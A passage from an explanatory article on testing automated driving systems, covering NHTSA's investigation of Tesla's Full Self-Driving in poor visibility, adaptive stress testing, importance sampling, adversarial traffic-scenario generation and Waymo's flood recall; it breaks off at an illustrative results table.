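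False alarms limit how sensitive such software can be. Suppose the view is degraded in one minute in every 1,000, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but also raises an alert in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alerts are false. In a test set with equal numbers of clear and degraded minutes, only about 1% of its alerts would be false. A tester who reports the second figure without adjusting for how rarely the view is degraded in real driving will badly underestimate how annoying the software is to use. Drivers who see many false alerts may start to ignore them, which gives the maker a reason to make the alerts rarer or less intrusive.

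### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also sent its cars a software update with what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver in time to respond.

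NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists the four crashes that prompted the investigation. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA learned of the crashes because it had ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving systems like FSD.

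NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla that November, described the alleged defect as FSD's failure to fully detect poor visibility or respond to it appropriately. The letter defined reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, unlike ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may clear. The agency also suspected that drivers did not know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. With FSD, the driver decides whether to use the system in fog, whereas a driverless taxi company makes that decision for its cars.

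On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis called EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The opening summary of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A car could in principle meet this standard even if its view of the road was very poor, provided it detected the problem and warned the driver early enough.

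By then NHTSA had listed nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA does not give the times in seconds, but an alert immediately before a crash is of little use to a driver who needs three seconds or more. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

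NHTSA calls fog and low sun relatively common. The edge case is a combination of poor visibility, something in the car's path, software that doesn't detect the poor visibility and a driver who doesn't step in.

### What nine crashes can establish

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

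"May have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented", because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts to it, and nobody can know how a driver would have reacted. According to Tesla's analysis, the update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes. Tesla started work on the update so soon after reporting the fatal crash that this crash is not a very demanding test of it. The other eight crashes would be more informative, but NHTSA does not identify the three that the update may have affected.

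The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A maker's labelling also affects its tests. If Tesla can't reliably find the crashes in which glare blinded the cameras, it can't replay them all to test a new version.

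Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate, because NHTSA would also need to know how far FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather. Human drivers also crash in fog, so without that mileage, nine crashes can't show whether FSD does better or worse than they do. The crashes are still enough to justify a closer look at the system's warnings, because they can show how it failed.

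The definition of a relevant crash has changed too. In 2024 NHTSA asked about crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and in 2026 it shortened this to 15 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers about 270 metres in 15 seconds, so most crashes in which FSD disengaged just before impact still count, but one in which it disengaged 20 seconds before impact no longer does.

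### What evidence NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests. Together they come close to a specification for testing a camera system in poor visibility.

NHTSA wants Tesla to report the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object (register that something is there) and classify it (identify what it is) in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must also state the fog density or visibility range for each figure. If it has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions, and on what basis.

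These distances limit how fast a car can safely drive. If FSD could classify a stopped car in a certain fog from no more than 40 metres, it could stop in time only from about 33 mph or less, given the reaction time and braking in the earlier examples. At higher speeds, avoiding a crash would depend on luck or on the driver seeing the stopped car before the cameras did.

NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured area after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged. Two further questions cover the time from first detection to any alert, and from an alert to disengagement. With these intervals, an engineer could work out how far inside a fog bank an obstacle must be for the driver to have a chance of avoiding it. Tesla must also describe any conditions that the system can't recognise at all, which is surely the hardest request to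 answer and may produce the most useful information.

NHTSA then asks about the data behind two versions of the software, which it calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test data contain, and when Tesla expanded or changed the datasets. It also requests ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. A regulator can use such counts to check roughly how well the data cover each condition. If only 12 of a test set's 100,000 images showed airborne dust, a good overall score would be almost no evidence of how well the software handles dust.

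For each version, Tesla has to report how often the software correctly recognised a degraded view, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly gave no alert. It must also give the threshold for issuing an alert. The threshold matters because a maker can always reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. NHTSA asks separately about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any trade-offs Tesla observed.

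In 2024 an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. There may be a good reason for it, such as too many false alarms, but a driver looking elsewhere could easily miss a silent yellow message. Both versions would pass a test that ends when the software displays the alert.

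### Tesla's position and its public claims

Tesla says that FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. On this view, a camera failure in fog need not cause a crash, because the driver is watching the road. This argument holds only if the driver is watching and can see better than the cameras.

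Some of Tesla's publicity has encouraged drivers to expect more of FSD. NHTSA's letter quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes a reply by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to someone who had written that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether each such statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

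In another of the quoted posts, Tesla said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that pace the fleet covers about 200 million miles a day, and would pass Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than a day and a half. But the figure includes all the miles the fleet drives, not just those with FSD engaged. A large fleet will certainly meet many rare situations, but Tesla still has to find them in its data, label them and confirm that the software handles them. Its account of its labelling limits suggests that labelling has been a weak point.

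NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation's preliminary stage, refers to an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished picture. If so, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum. It would also do little for fog, where the contrast is lost before the light enters the camera.

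Testing can show whether the claim holds. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, the test results in poor visibility, and a list of the hardware and software versions that use the method. It also wants Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection. In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal document it calls "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

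Outsiders can't check much of this, because Tesla's full test programme is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. Tesla also requested confidentiality for the whole of a later answer, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. The public documents therefore don't show whether Tesla has tested FSD extensively in fog and glare.

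### The investigation since July 2026

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the reduction of false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the questions about detection distances, warning times and training data.

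NHTSA had not announced a recall or found a defect by October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. When the engineering analysis began, Bloomberg News noted that such an analysis could give the agency grounds to seek a recall. The day NHTSA sent its letter about poor visibility, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

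On 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. If his account is right, an earlier warning on the screen would not have helped unless it also woke him.

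In November Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD to a first group of customers. Tesla promises better handling of speed in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions in the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). That figure covers all conditions, so the overall rate could have fallen 25-fold without any improvement in fog and glare if they had caused only 2% of critical interventions before. The notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, where stopping distances are longest and a driver needs the earliest warning.

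## Searching for failures in simulation

A tester can step through a range of fog densities, but other road users can behave in too many ways to test them all. If each of three nearby cars can do one of five things every second, such as brake or change lanes, there are about 10²¹ possible combinations over ten seconds.

Almost all of these combinations would end without a crash. A tester can use a program that chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones, instead of taking runs from a grid or at random. When the program searches for conditions that make the tested system fail, the scenarios it finds are called adversarial scenarios.

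Engineers may test a system to estimate how often it will fail in use or to find failures they can fix. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes a different kind of test for each purpose. To estimate a failure rate, engineers simulate many encounters between aircraft, drawn from a model of air traffic. To find weaknesses, they use stress tests, which make the encounters deliberately difficult.

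### How adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Without this focus on likelihood, a stress test can easily produce crashes that engineers learn nothing from. For example, if two simulated pilots dive straight at each other at the last moment, no system can keep them apart.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues set out the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). They tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older collision avoidance system called TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

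AST treats the search as a game against the tested system. The moves are disturbances, events that the system does not control, such as a pilot turning or starting to descend.

1. The tester supplies a model of real flights, which gives the probability of each disturbance.
2. At each time step the search program picks a disturbance, and the simulator works out where the aircraft go. The tested system responds as it would in the air.
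3. The run ends when the aircraft nearly collide or the time runs out.
4. The program scores the run. It deducts points for every unlikely disturbance and many more if there was no failure.
5. The program uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to pick high-scoring disturbances more often in later runs.
6. After a set number of runs, it returns the one with the best score.

One way to write the score is

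$$\text{score} = \sum_t \ln p(x_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system fails} \\ M + d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, d is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and M is a number large enough that any failure scores higher than any run without one. The distance matters most early on, when the program has not yet found a failure, because it identifies the harmless runs that came closest to one.

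Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest joint probability gets the best score. Suppose two aircraft nearly collide if one pilot reacts late (probability 0.1), the other turns slightly (0.05) and the first then levels off too early (0.1). The logarithms add up to −7.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 2,000. The aircraft also nearly collide if one pilot suddenly dives (probability one in a million), but that run scores only −13.8. AST would return the first run, a chain of fairly ordinary events that an engineer might not have thought of. It is the most likely failure the program has found, though a longer search might find a more likely one.

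Lee and colleagues searched encounters between two or three aircraft for failures and reported them to the ACAS X developers. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS by searching for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. These encounters are more useful than those in which both systems fail, because the success of TCAS shows that a safe response existed.

Researchers have since used AST on flight management systems, driving systems and large language models. Banks can run a similar search for the combination of market factors that would cost them the most.

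### How importance sampling turns failures into a failure rate

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how often failures will occur, if they know how often the dangerous situations arise outside the simulation. A list of failures is not enough to make this estimate.

Suppose another driver makes a certain dangerous manoeuvre in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the tested car then crashes one time in ten. If the car never crashes otherwise, simulating ordinary traffic will produce about one crash per million encounters. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the crash rate with a 10% standard error takes 100 crashes, or about 100 million simulated encounters.

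Now suppose the tester stages the manoeuvre in a tenth of the runs, which is 10,000 times as often as it really occurs. To correct for this, each crash that follows the manoeuvre counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. In 10,000 runs the tester stages the manoeuvre about 1,000 times and sees about 100 crashes. The estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000}}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

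This is the correct rate, again with a standard error of about 10%, from a ten-thousandth of the runs. In general, the estimate from n runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where P(xᵢ) is the probability of run i in real traffic, Q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not.

If the tester staged the manoeuvre in every run, about 900 runs would give the same precision. But the test would contain no ordinary encounters, so the tester could not find out whether the car also crashes in those.

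Even the 9,000 ordinary runs in the example may be too few. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every million ordinary encounters, which doubles its real crash rate. The 9,000 runs have a 99% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the estimate will be about half the real rate. If one run does contain such a crash, it counts as about 1.1 crashes, because ordinary encounters are slightly rarer in the test than in real traffic, and the estimate jumps to more than 50 times the real rate. The errors would average out over many repetitions of the test, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low and looks precise.

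Long simulations make the weights harder to control. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the simulated drivers' decisions. If a test doubles the probability of some choices and halves that of others, a run with 100 such choices can have a weight between 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰. A single rare run with a very large weight may then dominate the estimate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

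In the example, the tester knew in advance which manoeuvre was dangerous. In real traffic, how dangerous a manoeuvre is changes from moment to moment. A lane change that is harmless with a gap of 40 metres may cause a crash with a gap of 5 metres. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023).

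The curse of rarity also affects this training, because another driver's choice could lead to a crash in perhaps 30 of the 6,000 moments in a ten-minute drive. Feng and colleagues removed the other moments from the training data and joined these critical ones as if each directly followed the last.

This also keeps the weights manageable. At non-critical moments, the simulated drivers behave as they do in recorded traffic, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the weight of a long drive depends on only a few altered decisions.

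After tests in simulation, Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one. A computer added simulated vehicles around the car as it drove, so a vehicle could cut in dangerously without putting anyone at risk. These tests included the delays and errors of real steering and brakes. They were a weaker test of the car's sensors, which had no real traffic to detect.

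Feng and colleagues claim that their method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the estimated crash rate. If the same factors applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, a fleet would need to drive only 2,750 to 275,000 miles. However, the factors come from particular cars and traffic models, and deaths depend on how severe crashes are as well as how often they happen. The claim of no bias also depends on the simulated traffic having the same mix of behaviour as real traffic.

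### Four recent ways to create dangerous traffic

Many newer methods create dangerous traffic without estimating a crash rate. They often start from recorded drives, such as those in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and change something to put the car under test in danger.

The simplest change is to the path of a vehicle already in the recording. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with 32 possible paths from a model of ordinary traffic. Their program keeps the six that pass closest to the test car, then chooses the one most similar to known unsafe driving. To measure similarity, they trained a neural network on everyday traffic and then adjusted it with about 144 real crash scenarios from surveillance videos.

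This only works if another vehicle is close enough to endanger the test car. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of the opening frames in the Waymo dataset have no other road user within 10 metres of the test car, and that in 20% of the recordings the test car never moves. The paper's method, AdvScene, instead changes the opening scene by adding one vehicle and choosing its starting position and destination. Every vehicle then drives normally in a simulator, and reinforcement learning favours the choices that lead to crashes or near misses.

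*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) presents COSTER, a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. COSTER picks the moment in a recorded drive when speeds around the test car are likely to vary most, and creates a crash by placing a new vehicle in contact with the car, at a position and speed typical of recorded traffic. A second model then reconstructs the new vehicle's path backwards in time. COSTER could create a crash from 74% of the recorded drives, compared with about 9% for each of two earlier methods that change the path of an existing vehicle.

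*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight standard situations, such as a left turn across traffic or a car running a red light. Reinforcement learning controls another vehicle from moment to moment, using two scores. One predicts how likely the test car is to crash, and the other measures whether it could still avoid the crash by braking and steering. When a crash is unavoidable or about to become so, the training prioritizes the second score.

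| Method | What it varies | How it enforces plausibility | Driving models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCG | Path of an existing vehicle | Similarity to unsafe driving in everyday traffic and real crashes | Models that learn to drive in its scenarios | Success rate up by 3 to 4 percentage points after training |
| AdvScene | Start and destination of an added vehicle | Penalty for departing from realistic scenes, and rules against invalid ones | Three models, each in four kinds of traffic | At-fault crashes in 0.97% of runs, against 0.15% from recorded scenes |
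| COSTER | An added vehicle, from the crash backwards | Positions, speeds and paths learned from recorded traffic | Recorded drives, then models that learn from its scenarios | Collisions down from 32% to 22% on hard recorded drives after training |
| ScenePilot | Moves of another vehicle during the run | Crash must be physically avoidable | Three simple learned controllers and four other driving systems | Crashes in 89% of runs with the simple controllers, but 11% to 16% with three of the others |

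### Why the collision rates are hard to compare

ScenePilot's 89% and AdvScene's 0.97% do not mean that ScenePilot is 90 times better at finding failures. The three simple controllers in the ScenePilot tests receive only four pieces of information: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, how fast it is turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. They cannot detect a car approaching from the side, so it is not surprising that they hit it.

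Ruan and colleagues also tried 100 left-turn scenarios on a wider range of driving systems. The simulator's built-in autopilot crashed in 11% of them, and two neural-network planners crashed in 15% and 16%. The simple controllers crashed in 57% to 88%. An older method of creating scenarios made one of the simple controllers crash in 96% of runs but caused no crashes with one of the neural-network planners. A high collision rate may therefore be due more to a weak driving system than to a good scenario.

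Wu and colleagues tested AdvScene on better driving models, which completed more than 95% of ordinary recorded scenes. They separately counted the crashes they considered the test car's fault. An older method of placing vehicles caused crashes in 9.1% of runs, compared with 4.2% for AdvScene, but only about a tenth of its crashes were the test car's fault, compared with almost a quarter of AdvScene's.

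Even this definition of fault is crude. The test car counts as at fault whenever it is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second and its front hits something. It would therefore be at fault for hitting a vehicle that cut in two metres ahead, although the UN's model driver could not have avoided the crash either.

COSTER's collision rate is 100% by design, because it builds each scenario around a crash with a car that repeats its recorded drive. A car that could react might avoid many of these crashes. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier reviews agreed that the field lacks standard measures of scenario quality.

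A more practical measure is whether a driving model improves after training on the scenarios. Stoler and colleagues added their way of choosing paths to two earlier methods. The average success rate of the models they trained rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with one method and from 39.8% to 42.8% with the other. They report this as a 9.2% gain, which is relative to the earlier rates. The models improved almost entirely by leaving the road less often, and their crash rates hardly changed. They still failed in more than half of their drives, so they are far behind the systems in cars on sale.

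Ruan and colleagues report a much larger improvement. One of their simple controllers crashed in 85% of test scenarios before training on ScenePilot's scenarios and in 7% afterwards. They tested it on new routes, but in the same eight situations it had trained on. This is good evidence that the controller learned to handle those situations, but weak evidence of how it would handle others.

### Unrealistic traffic and unavoidable crashes

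A program that searches for crashes will find those caused by errors in the simulation as easily as those caused by errors in the driving system. If a simulated truck can move sideways faster than a real one, the search may well find a crash that depends on that extra speed. Engineers who then change the driving software to avoid that crash could make it worse in ordinary traffic, for example by making it brake too readily.

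Unrealistic starting conditions can cause the same problem. In tests by Kim and Choi, an earlier method that placed the new vehicle at random against the test car sent it off the road in 62% of scenarios, compared with 10% for COSTER. When they combined random placement with COSTER's model of the path leading up to the crash, the vehicle still left the road in 52% of scenarios. Most of the improvement therefore came from starting with a realistic crash.

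The usual remedy is to keep generated traffic close to recorded traffic, as AdvScene's penalty does. But recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so a strong penalty produces uneventful driving. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between realism and control. Its method first trains a model to drive realistically, then steers it towards a collision while it generates each path. This lets the tester adjust the balance, but someone still has to decide how much realism to give up.

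Stoler and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by using real crashes as a guide, since a real crash is both dangerous and possible. Their scenarios were easier, with test cars succeeding in 39% of them, compared with 32% and 33% for the two methods they built on. Stoler and colleagues accept the lower difficulty because the more extreme scenarios did not produce better drivers.

Other researchers reject implausible scenarios outright. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) discards any that break certain traffic rules or physical limits. It also discards those in which more than one vehicle hits the test car, because an engineer could not easily tell which vehicle caused the failure. Adding the rule and physics checks lowered the share of scenarios that produced the intended crash only slightly, from 92.6% to 92.4%, but the test car was replaying a recording and could not brake or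 swerve in response.

People can also judge plausibility directly. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked human drivers about the generated scenarios and tried some with real vehicles. They report that both checks confirmed the scenarios were plausible and dangerous. Such checks can expose absurd behaviour, but drivers can't reliably tell whether a plausible event happens once in ten thousand trips or once in ten million.

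A crash in a realistic scenario may still be unavoidable, so ScenePilot searches for crashes that the test car could physically have avoided. But its standard assumes that a driver reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the car allows, which no human can do. In the earlier cut-in example, with a closing speed of 20 km/h, instant full braking needs a gap of about 2 metres, while the UN's model driver needs 10. If the other vehicle cut in 5 metres ahead, instant full braking could prevent the crash, but the UN regulation would not require the car to avoid it. Such a scenario can show engineers what an automated car might achieve, but a regulator should not fail a car for it unless the regulator has already decided to require better than human performance.

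Rules meant to exclude unavoidable crashes can also remove useful scenarios. AdvScene rejects any scene where the added vehicle and the test car collide within the first second, because the test car has had no time to observe the danger. But a car may also have only a second to react because it approached a blind bend too fast, and a scenario has to start before the bend to test for that mistake.

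Stoler and colleagues left out surveillance videos in which the crash was unavoidable or poor image quality made the vehicles hard to follow. Excluding the poor-quality videos is sensible when a program has to extract the vehicles' paths, but it may remove crashes in fog, glare or heavy rain. A method that learns from the remaining videos may therefore miss how people drive in bad visibility.

### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

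If a car crashes in half of a search's simulated runs, it might crash once a week on real roads or once in a thousand years, depending on how often the car meets the conditions that the search chose.

AST calculates a probability for each run, but this is not a failure rate either. Suppose the most likely failure it finds is an exact sequence of 50 disturbances with a joint probability of one in a trillion. AST would return the same run whether this was the only sequence that leads to a crash, in which case the risk is negligible, or one of a million similar sequences that do, in which case the failure rate is about one in a million.

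One reply is that engineers can use a failure without knowing how often it happens. If a car fails to brake for a truck that any competent driver would have seen, the engineers can look for the cause at once. A tester who also needs a rate can use a search to find dangerous situations and importance sampling to weight them. Dense reinforcement learning does both in one process, which is its main advantage over methods that only produce crashes.

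A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* warns that neither stress tests nor estimates of failure rates guarantee performance, because they may not cover every possible scenario. Comparing two versions of a system is easier if both undergo the same search with the same number of runs, but one version may appear safer only because its failures are harder for that search to find.

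Scenarios that made an old version fail are not enough to test a new one. Wu and colleagues found that AdvScene mainly learns the weaknesses of one driving model, and that this learning doesn't transfer to unseen models. Ruan and colleagues report the opposite for ScenePilot, whose scenarios also made other controllers crash. But their main evidence comes from controllers that receive the same four pieces of information and so probably share the same weaknesses. It is safer to keep the old scenarios to check that repairs still work, and to run a new search whenever the software changes.

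### Events missing from the traffic model

Importance sampling can correct for testing an event too often, but not for leaving it out. Suppose that in the earlier example a trailer also comes loose in front of the car in one of every 200,000 encounters, and that the car hits it half the time. This adds 2.5 crashes per million encounters, for a real rate of 3.5 per million. If the traffic model has no loose trailers, the tester's estimate stays at one per million. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate.

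A similar error arises if the model includes an event but gives it the wrong exposure. If the dangerous manoeuvre occurs once in 50,000 encounters, instead of the assumed once in 100,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. This error is easier to correct because the tester can change the weights without rerunning the simulations. A careful tester would report the crash rate for a range of plausible exposures.

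To find events missing from the recordings, researchers add outside knowledge. Liu, Guo and colleagues gave a large language model 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that lead to crashes, and asked it to invent threats. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck while another vehicle blocks the test car's view. The surveillance videos that Stoler and colleagues used are another outside source. Both sources can widen a search, but they don't show how often the new events happen. A tester can add an event such as a loose trailer to the list of failures to fix, but can't include it in the crash rate without estimating how often cars encounter it.

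The rule of three at least gives an upper limit on the exposure of an event that is missing from the data. COSTER's models were trained on about 530,000 nine-second scenes. If an event appears in none of them, and the scenes are independent, its exposure could still be as high as 5.7 per million scenes. If the car crashed every time the event occurred, it could cause nearly six times as many crashes as the dangerous manoeuvre in the example, counting each scene as one encounter.

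To lower the limit to 0.1 per million, the tester would need 30 million scenes without the event, or about 75,000 hours of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night could record that in a month. Recording exposure is therefore much more practical than waiting for crashes, provided that the scenes come from varied places and seasons and someone can recognise the event. Tesla's difficulty in finding relevant crashes in its own data suggests that recognising the event is not easy.

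## Waymo's generated scenarios and the flooded roads of 2026

A generative model trained on general video can simulate driving events that a fleet may never have recorded, such as encounters with a tornado or a loose trailer, because people have filmed plenty of both. Waymo announced such a model, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. In April, one of Waymo's driverless cars drove onto a flooded road, and within weeks the company recalled thousands of vehicles.

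### How the World Model makes a scenario

A world model is a neural network that generates what happens next in an environment, depending on what someone in it does. Google DeepMind, another Alphabet company, trained one called Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. Genie 3 produces realistic three-dimensional scenes that a user can move through. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from a company's own driving recordings, so Waymo started from Genie 3 to simulate situations its fleet had never encountered.

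Waymo's cars also use lidar, and ordinary videos contain no lidar data. Waymo therefore trained the model further to produce lidar readings that match the camera images it generates, in the form Waymo's own sensors would record.

Engineers can control a scene through the car's driving, the layout or a text description. Driving control lets them return to a recorded trip and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Some simulators rebuild a street from recorded images, but their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The World Model fills in the missing views with invented ones. Layout control sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Engineers can use text to change the time of day or the weather, or to request an entirely new scene.

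Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, which it considers the most realistic because they come from actual footage. Its published examples of fully generated scenes include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

A prompt such as "a flooded street" is only a functional scenario. The model turns it into a scene that the software can drive through, but the tester has not set the depth of the water and may have no way to measure it. To find the depth at which a car refuses to drive on, a tester would want the same street under 5, 15 and 30 centimetres of water. Waymo says that text prompts can control the weather, but it does not describe a setting for water depth.

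### What Waymo has not reported

Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement included no measurements of realism. As with simulated fog, a tester could check the realism by running the same software on a real recorded drive and on a generated copy of it.

Generating lidar data for a flood would need particular care because still water, like a mirror, reflects much of a laser pulse away from the car, so the sensor may receive little or no echo from the surface. Genie 3 could learn from videos what a flood looks like, but not how lidar responds to one. Unless Waymo's own recordings contain many flooded roads, the model has to extrapolate the lidar data from other conditions.

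Waymo also does not report how many scenarios it generates, how it selects them, what share of its operational design domain they cover or how often its software fails in them. It mentions billions of miles of simulated driving, but a billion miles of ordinary traffic could include no floods. Striking examples, such as an elephant, are not evidence of coverage either. Heavy rain does flood streets in San Francisco, where a car will almost never meet an elephant.

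The flooded cul-de-sac shows that the model can produce a flood on a low-speed street, but Waymo's trouble in April happened on a faster road.

### The flooded road of 20 April 2026

On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed on 6 May. According to Waymo, the defect is that its cars may slow but not stop after detecting such water on higher-speed roads, and a car that enters the water can lose control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

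Waymo gave no cause in the report. The car may have recognised the water too late. Suppose the software takes half a second to react and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. It needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and 49 metres from 40 mph. If it recognises the water from 30 metres away, it stops in time from 25 mph, but from 40 mph it enters the water at about 27 mph.

Another possibility is that the software judged it safer to continue. Stopping on a fast road has its own danger, because a driver behind may hit the stationary car. Software that compares the two risks should stop if

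$$q\,L > r\,R$$

where q is the probability that the water is impassable, L is the cost of driving into impassable water, r is the probability that someone hits the stopped car, and R is the cost of that crash. Let q be 0.2 and L be 50,000 dollars, so that driving on has an expected cost of 10,000 dollars. On a slow street, with r at 1% and R at 20,000 dollars, stopping costs only 200 dollars and the car stops. On a fast road, with r at 5% and R at 250,000 dollars, stopping costs 12,500 dollars and the car drives on. If the software underestimates q, or assumes traffic behind the car when the road is empty, it will drive on when it should stop.

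Waymo's wording fits a decision to continue better than it fits late detection of the water. But the report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, or confirm that the software makes a comparison like this one.

### How a flood test could miss the failure

Under either explanation, the car's response depends on both the water and the speed of the road. Suppose a tester runs 100 flood scenarios, 90 of them on slow streets, and gets these invented results.

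| Road | Runs | Water detected | Car slowed | Car stopped before the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 40 mph | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

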